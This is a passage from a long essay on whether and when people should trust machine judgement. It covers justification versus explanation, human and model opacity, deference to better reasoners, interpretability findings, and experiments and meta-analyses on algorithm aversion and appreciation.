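Someone who asks "Why did you do that?" may want to know the cause of a decision or its justification. Philosophers call the considerations that moved someone to act motivating reasons, and those that count in favour of the act normative reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of a man who donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other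 patients at risk.

Babic and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations of AI are supposed to show what actually produced a decision, but usually fail to. They think that people affected by an automated decision should ask for reasons that justify it instead. They compare this to an American appeals judge, who looks for legal errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what really moved the trial judge.

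They apply this to a program that ranks patients waiting for a kidney. A hospital might justify a patient's place by how badly he needs a transplant and how likely it is to succeed. It should also be able to say that his race played no part. Suppose the program puts 50 white patients in their fifties, all in poor health, ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. Babic and colleagues think this ranking would be very hard to justify, however the program works. They conclude that a model can deserve trust without an explanation if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. People would have to write the justifications, because that takes moral judgement.

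The distinction helps, but it doesn't make causes irrelevant. Babic and colleagues argue that understanding an algorithm doesn't always increase trust in it. Their example is a transparent program that ranks patients fairly except that it penalises anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this program would trust it less, but they would know about the flaw only because they could read the program. If an opaque model had the same flaw, its overall ranking might still look fair because few patients would be affected. The hospital could probably find a respectable justification for each driver's place after the fact. Even the statement that race played no part is a claim about what caused the ranking.

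Appeals courts don't completely ignore what caused a decision either. Babic and colleagues note that evidence of a bribe would matter however good the trial judge's written reasons were. The EU's Court of Justice went further in the Austrian credit-check case by requiring an account of what the company had actually done.

Babic and colleagues would not require a justification for every automated decision. They would probably require one for decisions about scarce medical care, but not for each high-speed trade. They argue, among other things, that having to justify a decision limits power because it gives other people something to challenge. That applies equally to a hospital committee that ranks patients without a machine.

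### Seven differences between people and language models

A language model can write a justification for almost any decision on request. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, warn that such text can look like the product of human judgement although the process behind it is quite different. They divide human judgement into seven stages and describe a "fault line" at each one:

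| Fault line | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Interpret a whole situation | Cut text into standard pieces |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and other minds | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
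| Causality | Reason about causes and about what might have happened instead | Depend on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
| Value | Have values, and face consequences if they are wrong | Predict likely words, with nothing at stake for them |

Some researchers use the word "Epistemia" for when plausible language takes the place of checking whether a claim is justified. The reader feels that she knows something, but she hasn't judged it. They think this can happen even when the answer is correct, and that better models increase the danger because they are more persuasive.

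A language model has no childhood memories and can't lose its job over a bad answer, but the claims about causality and metacognition are more doubtful. In Anthropic's Texas experiment, the model evidently used an intermediate step to get from Dallas to Austin, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models lack any genuine reasoning. A model always outputs something, but the output can be "I don't know", and researchers can test whether it gives that answer mainly to questions it would otherwise get wrong.

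The description of people is also too flattering. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment could have said they didn't know why they preferred one pair of stockings, but they gave reasons. The people who defended a face they had rejected also gave a plausible explanation instead of checking.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, make a similar objection. They accept that the danger is real but think the comparison is unfair, because it sets a person supported by a whole society beside a model without its tools, users and institutions. People often mistake correlation for causation and are overconfident, but in Cabitza and Colombo's view, human knowledge is often reliable because written records, replication, adversarial review and other practices catch such errors. Astronomers can learn from a telescope even though it doesn't perceive anything as they do. Maclure had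 also said that comparing isolated minds and machines was a mistake, although he used the point to argue for stricter demands on AI.

Cabitza and Colombo compare two ways for a doctor to use the same language model. In the first, she just asks it a question. In the second, the system also retrieves passages from an accredited medical guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, and shows her where the sources conflict. She must then verify and countersign each claim before it goes into the patient's record. The model is equally opaque in both cases, but in the second she can trace a claim to its source and someone is responsible for it.

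Quattrociocchi and colleagues had called additions such as retrieval "partial mitigations rather than epistemic solutions" and worried that they might even make the problem worse by giving the output more authority. Experiments would have to settle part of this disagreement. A countersignature protects nobody if a tired doctor signs everything. Recruiters put in less effort when they had a more accurate system, which suggests that this is a real risk.

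Cabitza and Colombo have the better argument on whether the output of a system without beliefs can support knowledge. The kernel of a proof assistant has no beliefs or values either, and mathematicians can rely on it because of what it checks.

### Which standard follows from human opacity

If human minds are opaque, it is inconsistent to reject a machine only because its real reasons are hidden while accepting a doctor whose real reasons are too. But one could remove the inconsistency by asking either less of machines or more of people.

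The double-standard argument justifies lower demands on machines only if people are right to accept each other's simplified reasons. The evidence for its first premise makes that harder to believe. If a recruiter's stated reasons may have nothing to do with her decisions, applicants have cause to be dissatisfied with her. Young (2022) also describes research suggesting that people may accept human decisions partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. If so, their acceptance is weak evidence that human reasons are good enough.

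Asking more of people makes sense, but nobody can report what really happened in their own brain. An employer can, however, make recruiters write down their criteria before they see any applications, and can compare the recruiters' decisions across many applicants. Maclure, Da Silva, and Cabitza and Colombo also look to institutional checks like these for protection. The best-supported conclusion is that decisions by people and by machines should both face such checks.

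The checks can't be identical, though. Some tests are much easier to run on a model than on a person. An auditor can give a model the same job application a thousand times and change only the applicant's name, while a recruiter would soon notice. But if 200 hospitals use the same classifier, they may all miss the same unusual type of melanoma, whereas 200 doctors are less likely to all make the same mistake. An update can also change how the classifier behaves at every hospital overnight. So regulators have good reason to require more testing of the classifier than of any one doctor, both before it goes into use and after each update.

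In the mole clinic, fair treatment would mean checking both the doctor's and the classifier's verdicts against the pathologist's results, and offering the patient a second opinion whether she relied on the doctor or the classifier. A defendant refused bail, whether by a judge or a program, needs not only accuracy figures but also a reason that applies to his own case and a hearing before someone who can reverse the decision.

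## The argument that sound reasoning may exceed human understanding

An appeal hearing works only if the people there can follow the reasons for the decision. But a machine might reason in ways that people couldn't follow, even if it hid nothing. If some of that reasoning is sound, requiring that people be able to follow the reasoning behind every answer will make them reject some correct answers.

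An early version of this problem came from computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) pointed out that philosophers from Locke to Kuhn had treated science as something people do. He argued that a growing number of fields now have "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities", so people have to understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. He called this the anthropocentric predicament.

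Humphreys defined opacity relative to a person and a time, and called a process essentially opaque to someone if, by her nature, she cannot know all the steps that matter. Which steps matter can vary from person to person. A step that one mathematician counts as part of a theorem's justification may strike another as too trivial to mention.

On this definition, opacity is a property of a process rather than of the question it answers. Suppose a program counted the handshakes among a billion people one at a time. Someone checking one per second would need about 16 billion years to check all of the roughly $5 \times 10^{17}$ handshakes, but the formula $n(n-1)/2$ gives the same total in one line. Humphreys likewise accepted that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now only simulate.

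### Length, complexity and missing concepts

People who say that a machine's reasoning exceeds human understanding may mean that it is too long to follow, too complex to hold in mind, or based on concepts people can't form.

The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture is beyond human understanding only because of its length. Nobody could read it all, but people can understand any step they choose and leave the rest to a proof checker. Scientists have long divided up work so that no one person understands all of it. Humphreys thought simulations went further, because even a group of people couldn't reproduce or understand all the steps.

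Dividing up the work would not make the skin classifier understandable. A thousand people could each check some of its multiplications, and none of them would know why it labeled a mole "malignant". Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence in it without already having those concepts. A person who has the concept of temperature can summarise the motion of all those molecules in one number, so what is too complex for people depends partly on which concepts they have.

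The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that people can't acquire some concepts. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A monkey, for example, can't form the concept of an electron. McGinn thought people were in the same position with whatever connects the brain to consciousness. They can observe their experiences by looking inward and brain cells by examining a brain, but neither method shows them the connection. He didn't think the connection was miraculous, and he thought a different kind of mind might find it simple.

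Humphreys's argument doesn't depend on McGinn's. A simulation can be essentially opaque just because it runs through more steps than anyone could examine, even if a schoolchild could understand each one. Science's reliance on such simulations is therefore not evidence that machines use concepts people can't form.

It is also hard to see how anyone could recognise cognitive closure in themselves, because failing to understand something feels the same whether the obstacle is permanent or temporary. Daniel Dennett added that monkeys don't understand even the questions about electrons, whereas people do understand the question McGinn says they can't answer. This makes monkeys a poor comparison, but it doesn't rule out cognitive closure, since people might be able to ask questions whose answers are beyond them.

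People can also extend what they grasp with tools and notation. Few can multiply 3,487 by 926 in their heads, but many can do it on paper. Nobody can picture a space with four dimensions, yet a student can calculate how far a point in it is from the origin by adding one term to the usual formula:

$$\sqrt{x^2+y^2+z^2+w^2}$$

A defender of McGinn could reply that the student is following a rule without grasping what four-dimensional space is. By that standard, few physicists grasp quantum mechanics. If being able to calculate with a concept and use it to solve new problems counts as grasping it, there is no clear example of a concept that people can never grasp.

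### Deferring to the better reasoner

People disagree about what to do if some machines reason soundly in ways people can't follow. Some conclude that we should defer to such machines, others that we should refuse to rely on them, and others that we should try to extend human concepts until we can follow their reasoning. These responses are incompatible as general policies.

The case for deference draws on Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which argues that a person may believe something on another's authority if she conscientiously judges that this is more likely to lead her to the truth than working it out herself. The authority's view then replaces her own reasons for or against the belief, rather than being weighed alongside them, an idea Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Someone who overrules a better judge whenever her own reasons seem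 stronger will make many of the mistakes she was trying to avoid.

The mole clinic shows how this can happen. The classifier is right in 95 of 100 cases and the doctor in 90. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in about 14 cases out of 100, and the classifier will be right in 9.5 of those. If the doctor overruled it every time they disagreed, the clinic would get 90 cases right instead of 95. She does better than deferring to the classifier only if more than half of the verdicts she overrules are wrong, but on average only about a third of the verdicts she disagrees with are wrong.

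Some philosophers have extended Zagzebski's test to AI systems because it is about reaching the truth, although she had human authorities in mind and a classifier has no beliefs for anyone to adopt. The possibility that sound reasoning exceeds human understanding strengthens their case. A student's failure to follow Gödel's proof gives her little reason to doubt it. If a machine's reasoning is as far beyond a doctor as Gödel's is beyond the student, the doctor's failure to follow it is little evidence that it is wrong.

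One can accept that the machine is usually better and still deny that a person should set her own reasons aside. Jennifer Lackey has objected that someone who sets them aside has no way left to notice when an authority has gone badly wrong. The doctor may also have information the classifier lacks, such as that the mole has been growing.

A system can be far better than people overall and still make mistakes that a person would easily avoid. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that was much stronger than any professional. Researchers had trained a second program to look for weaknesses in the first, and Pelrine learned the tactic it found. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while also playing elsewhere on the board, and the program didn't defend them until it was too late. He said a human player would have spotted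 the danger quite easily.

Deference also requires people to identify the better reasoner. They can do this in Go by watching who wins, and in mole diagnosis by waiting for the pathologist's report. It is much harder with advice on questions such as the effects of a tax reform over fifty years. If people can judge such advice only by following the reasoning, and they can't follow it, they don't know whether the adviser reasons better than they do.

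### Refusing to rely on what nobody can correct

People on the other side conclude that nobody should rely on reasoning they can't understand, at least in serious matters. All reasoners make mistakes, and people limit the harm by finding and correcting them. If nobody can follow a machine's reasoning, nobody can tell a brilliant step from a mistaken one. The premise that some sound reasoning is incomprehensible gives no reason to think that any particular piece of incomprehensible reasoning is sound, since nonsense is incomprehensible too.

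The danger may also grow over time, because doctors who always accept the classifier's output may lose the skill they would need to notice that it had begun to fail. If a decision is irreversible, discovering the failure later may not help.

The weak step is the claim that people can't correct what they don't understand. Engineers can retrain a classifier when pathologists find melanomas it missed, without knowing why it missed them. A proof assistant can reject an invalid proof that nobody has understood. To correct an answer, people need an independent way to find out that it is wrong, and understanding the reasoning is only one. The argument is therefore strong only where no other check exists or the results would come too late.

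Refusing to use the classifier would also do harm, because the clinic's patients would get more wrong verdicts from the doctor. A supporter of refusal has to show that the mistakes people couldn't correct would do more harm than these extra errors.

### Extending human concepts

A more hopeful response is to learn from the machine. As late as the eighteenth century, some European mathematicians rejected negative numbers as absurd, but children now use them to read thermometers. If a machine has found a concept that improves its answers, people who learned the concept could benefit from the added accuracy without giving up the ability to correct the machine, because they would be better able to judge its next answer.

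Teaching people the machine's reasoning assumes that the useful part can be put in terms they understand. A version simple enough to teach may leave out whatever made the system accurate, which is the same problem Rudin sees in simple explanations of complex models. Learning also takes time, and a doctor might spend a year mastering one new way of assessing moles while an updated classifier could acquire hundreds overnight. And if McGinn is right about cognitive closure, people will never be able to learn some concepts.

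How far this approach can go depends on whether machines use concepts that people lack, and whether people can learn them. Researchers have started to look for evidence on both questions.

### Whether language models use concepts that people lack

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models may draw distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. They call the internal patterns behind such distinctions "xeno-representations".

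The most useful idea in this argument is that locating a representation is different from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern that reliably appears when a model processes certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social situations. Suppressing it might change the model's word choice and planning in the same way each time. The researchers would then know where the pattern was and what it did, but might still be unable to say what the proofs, music and social situations had in common.

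Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are far more possible distinctions than descriptions. Let $Z$ be the set of a model's possible internal states. Each property distinguishes the states that have it from those that don't, so it corresponds to a subset of $Z$. If the model's activity can vary continuously, $Z$ is infinite. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, so one could in principle list them all, starting with those of one symbol, then those of two, and so on.

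But no list can include every property. Georg Cantor's argument shows why. Take any list of properties $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$ and a matching list of different states $z_1, z_2, z_3, \ldots$, then define a new property

$$D = \{\, z_i : z_i \notin P_i \,\}$$

The first state has $D$ exactly when it lacks $P_1$, so $D$ can't be $P_1$. The second state rules out $P_2$ in the same way, and so on through the list. So some properties have no finite description.

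Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of states. With $N$ states there are $2^N$ properties. Any of them could be described by listing the states that have it, but the list would usually be far too long to be useful. Ten units that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and therefore $2^{1024}$ properties, or about $10^{308}$. There are only about $10^{200}$ texts of up to 100 characters using a set of 100 symbols, so most of these properties can't be described in a text that short.

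The argument is valid, but it applies equally to ten light switches, which nobody thinks have alien concepts. Most of these properties are arbitrary collections of states, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. They count a property as a representation only if the model consistently tracks something with it and uses it in its calculations, and they say that only experiments can show whether trained models use representations that people can't interpret.

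In one respect, the argument can't support its conclusion. A trained model is a finite file of numbers and instructions, so any distinction it computes has at least one finite description, namely the relevant part of that file. This means no real model can compute a property that no finite text can describe. Counting properties doesn't settle the question that matters, which is whether people could ever find a description short and meaningful enough to understand.

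Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples of xeno-representations. One is a single pattern that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected chord at the end of a musical phrase, an exception to a legal rule, and a late step that changes a program's result. They suggest that "expectation violation" would only roughly capture what these share. But a person might learn the more exact concept from enough examples, much as children learn what irony is. Their proposed test is to look for patterns that have stable effects but that researchers can't label consistently. This test has a similar weakness, since the labels might fail because the researchers' methods are poor or because nobody has found the right word yet.

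They are more persuasive about why the lack of examples proves little. Interpretability researchers usually start with a concept they already have, such as deception or refusal, and search for a pattern that matches it, so it isn't surprising that most of what they find is familiar. Pierucci and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI agents trained to cooperate developed ways of communicating that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. Such codes may still express ordinary concepts, though.

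Their own conclusion is that people should learn to detect, test and constrain such patterns before they understand them, and interpret them later where possible, which doesn't fit neatly with either deference or refusal.

### Concepts that have names

In July 2026 the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported that an important part of a language model's reasoning uses concepts with ordinary names. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which internal pattern, on average across a thousand sample texts, made the model more likely to output it at that point or later. They called the activity made up of these patterns the "J-space", after the Jacobian, the table of rates of change used in the calculation.

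In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the calculation, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar replacements on 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed to match the new concept in 70% of trials.

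Only about 25 of the J-space's patterns are typically active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers removed the most active patterns across many layers of the network, the model's accuracy on multi-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Most of the tests used Anthropic's models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* attempts to reproduce a small example on an open model.

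This is evidence against the idea that a language model's multi-step reasoning uses only concepts foreign to people. If it did, replacing "spider" with "ant" shouldn't have given the answer for ants. It is weaker evidence that the model has no such concepts, because the method looks only for patterns linked to single words or word fragments, so a concept without a name would not show up directly. At some points, the top-ranked words made no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether this was noise, a concept that takes several words to express, or something real that they failed to recognise.

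People may also be able to understand the other 90% or more of the activity. The researchers gave the model passages with lines of roughly equal length and had it continue them. It started each new line at about the right place, but no numbers for the line length appeared in the J-space. When they asked it how long the lines were, the numbers did appear. So a model can use information that is missing from its J-space even when people can easily put that information into words. According to the researchers, much of the activity outside the J-space seems to keep track of grammar and the form of the text.

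### Learning from chess and Go programs

Board games offer a more direct test of whether people can learn a machine's ideas. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They searched its internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts, then kept the concepts that seemed to be missing from human play and that another neural network could learn from examples.

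They then tested the concepts on four top grandmasters. The players first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that goes beyond what people know but is "not beyond human grasp".

Four players is a very small sample. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved by luck about once in 16 such studies. Practice may also have helped, since the players had already worked on similar positions before the second round. And because the researchers had discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another network, the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, but not whether they could learn all of them.

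The evidence from Go covers many more people but is less controlled. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and professionals soon began to train with programs of similar strength. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choices. This involved 58 billion hypothetical game patterns, or about 10,000 per move.

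Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. According to Scientific American, new moves contributed more to the improvement on average than known ones.

Shin and colleagues say only that the programs "may have" caused this, because they had no comparison group of professionals without access to them. Since a program judged the moves, a player could also score well by copying the moves a program rated highest, even if she had no idea why they were good. But the researchers found that memorisation didn't account for all of the improvement. A game of Go also soon reaches positions that nobody has studied, where a player has to apply what she has learned.

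These results favour trying to extend human concepts, at least in games. But games are an unusually easy case, because players find out within hours whether an idea worked and can try it again the next day. A doctor who learned a new way to predict heart attacks might wait ten years to find out whether it worked. Even in Go, people have closed only part of the gap. After a decade of studying these programs, the best professionals still lose to them in ordinary games.

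## When people reject machine judgement and when they prefer it

Go professionals began learning from programs soon after losing to them. Clinical psychologists were much less welcoming in 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared expert judgement with simple statistical rules. The studies covered questions such as how well students would do and whether prisoners would break parole. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that the rules did better. A larger review in 2000, covering 136 studies of human health and behaviour, put the rules' average advantage at 10%.

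Daniel Kahneman later wrote that clinicians met Meehl's ideas with "hostility and disbelief". Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, quote this remark but point out that for decades the evidence for such distrust was anecdotal. If the distrust was real, opacity doesn't explain it well, because a typical rule was a weighted sum, like the heart-risk equation, and a clinician could have followed every step.

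### People who saw the model make mistakes

Dietvorst and his colleagues tested this distrust. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used information such as test scores, essay quality and work experience to predict how real past students had ranked among their classmates on a combined measure of grades, other students' respect and career success. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers told participants that thoughtful analysts had built the model, but didn't show them how it worked.

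One of four groups made 15 practice predictions and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's predictions and the true results, a third made their own predictions and also saw the model's, and the last skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. The model's predictions earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

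People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. The published test statistics imply that the rate was about 40 percentage points lower in the group who saw the model's predictions as well as their own than in the groups who never saw the model's. Seeing the model's errors also lowered people's confidence in it, but seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

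Across five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecaster perform, and the model did better for 610 of them (83%). The 741 were still among the least likely to choose the model. Even those who saw it do better were usually less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform, though in one experiment that difference could easily have been due to chance.

The resistance was weaker in a second task, where the model's advantage was larger. People ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and made almost twice as much error as the model. In the bigger of two experiments, those who had seen the model perform were only about 15 percentage points less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63%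 of those who hadn't. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the size of the advantage may not be the reason.

### A small power to adjust the output

In 2018 the same researchers reported, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, that people are much more likely to use a model if they can change its output slightly. They asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to take the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use them, compared with 76% when they could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

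People chose the model more often when they could adjust its predictions, but the size of the adjustment allowed made almost no difference. In a later experiment with 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 71% when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 and 68% for 2. Even the 2-percentile limit, which is small next to the model's average error of 17.5, raised use by about 20 percentage points. People who could adjust the predictions were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

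Giving people more freedom to change the model's predictions worked less well. In the airline task, some people could overrule the model completely for 10 of 20 states. They chose to use the model just as often as people who could make only small adjustments, but their predictions were no better than those of people who couldn't adjust it at all.

This remedy suits numerical estimates better than category labels. A doctor could move a classifier's estimate of cancer risk from 30% to 32%, but couldn't make a similarly small change to the label "benign".

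### The same advice under two labels

Logg and her colleagues, by contrast, found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them 163 pounds as advice, and let them guess again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses. Since averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that the advice came from other people and tell others that it came from an algorithm.

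They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it completely. If she first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163, and moves to 149, she has covered 6 of the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.30. The average weight was 0.30 when the advice came from "other people" and 0.45 when the same number came from "an algorithm". A weight of 0.45 would have taken her to 152. The correct answer was 164 pounds, so moving further toward the advice improved the estimate.

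The label had a similar effect when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and her colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, some people received advice from one randomly chosen person, and others from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates. Someone who wants to be accurate should generally give one other person's guess a weight of about 0.5, and Logg and her colleagues argue that the combined estimate of 314 people deserves a weight of 1. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24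 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the weight recommended for it.

### Which human the machine is up against

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from what people were comparing the machine with. Logg and her colleagues borrowed the airline task from Dietvorst's group and asked people to choose before they had seen anyone perform. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. In Dietvorst's original experiments, people who had seen no predictions also either preferred the model or were about evenly split. The two groups' results therefore broadly agree for people who have no experience of the machine, and Dietvorst's main finding is about how people respond after they have seen it perform.

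Hearing about errors may have a similar effect. In the 2018 version of the airline task, people learned in advance that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, and only 47% chose it over their own predictions when they couldn't adjust it. The comparison with Logg's study is only suggestive, because these participants chose for 20 predictions at once, while Logg's chose for one.

The preference can reverse when the alternative is an expert. In a 2006 experiment by Promberger and Baron, people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation about an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Logg and her colleagues, who kept the advice identical in their own experiments, object that such comparisons don't isolate the effect of the machine, because people may reasonably think a doctor's advice is better.

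Experts also respond to advice differently from the public. Logg's group gave the same tasks to 70 professionals in US national security, most of whom worked for the government, and to 301 members of the public. The public again gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and those who received algorithmic advice made less accurate forecasts than members of the public who received it. But the accuracy result is based on only three forecasts, and in one of them the advice was badly wrong.

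Neither finding is encouraging for the mole classifier, because patients would compare it with a doctor, and the person deciding whether to use it may be a doctor.

### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. The researchers could also change how subjective a task seemed. According to Boston University's summary of the research, people were more likely to click on an advert for algorithmic dating advice if it presented choosing a date as a matter for quantifiable data. The research included laboratory studies with over 1,400 people and two online field studies with more than 56,000. Clicks record what people do, which questionnaires don't, but clicking on an advert takes little effort.

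This seems to conflict with how heavily Logg's participants weighed an algorithm's predictions of romantic attraction. They may have done so because predicting a number on a scale made a subjective matter look objective. The human advice also came from strangers, whereas in earlier studies that Logg and her colleagues cite, people choosing books, films and jokes relied more on their friends than on recommendation software.

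### Combining the experiments

In 2025 several teams published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies statistically. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, with a Cohen's $d$ of −0.21. This measure expresses the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, which is roughly how much individual answers typically vary:

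$$d = \frac{\text{average response to AI} - \text{average response to a human}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If people rate their trust in a diagnosis from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a $d$ of −0.21 means that the average rating is about 0.3 points lower when the diagnosis comes from AI than when it comes from a human. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person rating the human's diagnosis would give a higher score than a randomly chosen person rating the AI's about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion.

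The aversion shrank over the two decades of research that Zehnle and her colleagues covered, and was close to zero in the most recent years. It was stronger in transport and public safety than in business. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and also found a "small, decreasing reluctance" to accept AI. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

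Individuals can prefer a human or an algorithm even when the average preference is near zero. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when choosing between the two in a range of settings. Some became more inclined to choose the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others didn't change their minds.

Xin Qin and colleagues tried to explain why the results vary so much, in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025). They combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, and had coders rate each task on whether AI seemed more capable than people at it and whether it seemed to need treatment tailored to the individual. People preferred AI only when it seemed more capable and the task didn't seem personal. These are the average values of $d$ after the researchers removed eight outlying results:

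| | Task does not seem personal | Task seems personal |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting sales and estimating the period of a painting. They prefer a person for tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI does this about as well or better. The same task can also seem personal to one party and not to another. A recruiter may regard ranking CVs as routine, while the applicants want a person to consider them individually.

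The pattern is only a tendency. For the kind of task where people preferred AI on average, Qin and colleagues' 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to +0.67, so some new studies should still find aversion. The coders also judged how the tasks would seem to people, and participants in the original experiments may have seen them differently. When the researchers sorted the tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, these categories did not identify where people would prefer AI. This suggests that knowing how analytical a task is won't be enough to predict whether people will accept a machine, though it doesn't refute Castelo and his colleagues, who changed how a given task appeared.

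The meta-analyses also differ on robots. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports that, in Qin's analysis, people favoured AI more when it was a physical robot than when it was an intangible algorithm. Zehnle and her colleagues found that robots and other embodied AI drew the most negative responses. The two teams used different sets of articles and may have classified the machines differently.

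### Stated preferences and actual reliance

Many of these experiments asked people what they would prefer in imagined situations. Dietvorst's and Logg's groups used real outcomes and usually paid participants for accuracy, but the stakes were a few dollars. Someone who would turn down a computer's advice about an imaginary operation might accept it if the alternative were a three-month wait for a surgeon.

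It isn't clear whether studies overstate or understate people's aversion to machine judgement. Qin and colleagues found more favourable responses to AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, so people may accept machines less readily than they say. But Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion shrank as experiments became more realistic, which suggests that artificial experiments exaggerate it.

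Most of the evidence is also old by the standards of AI. The newest articles in Qin's analysis date from 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year. Dietvorst's group used "algorithm" to mean any forecasting formula based on evidence, and their participants couldn't ask it questions or argue with it. People may respond differently to a language model they have used every day for a year than to a formula they have just heard of. The fall in aversion over time could reflect growing familiarity, better machines or a change in what researchers studied.

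*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer errors, but they may have been better run in other ways, so the algorithms may not explain the difference.

Widespread use does not show that people prefer a machine's judgement either, because a chatbot is also quick, cheap and available at midnight. Someone who asks it about a mole at that hour may have no one else to ask until morning, and may still want a dermatologist to decide whether to remove the mole.

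## Explanations of the resistance, and whether it is a mistake

Psychologists have tested five explanations for why a patient might want a dermatologist, rather than a program, to decide about her mole. She may think she understands how a dermatologist decides, or fear that a program will ignore whatever is unusual about her. She may also believe that such decisions need a mind, that machines can't learn from their mistakes, or that some decisions should be left to people. An interpretable classifier would address only some of these concerns.

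### Believing that one understands the doctor

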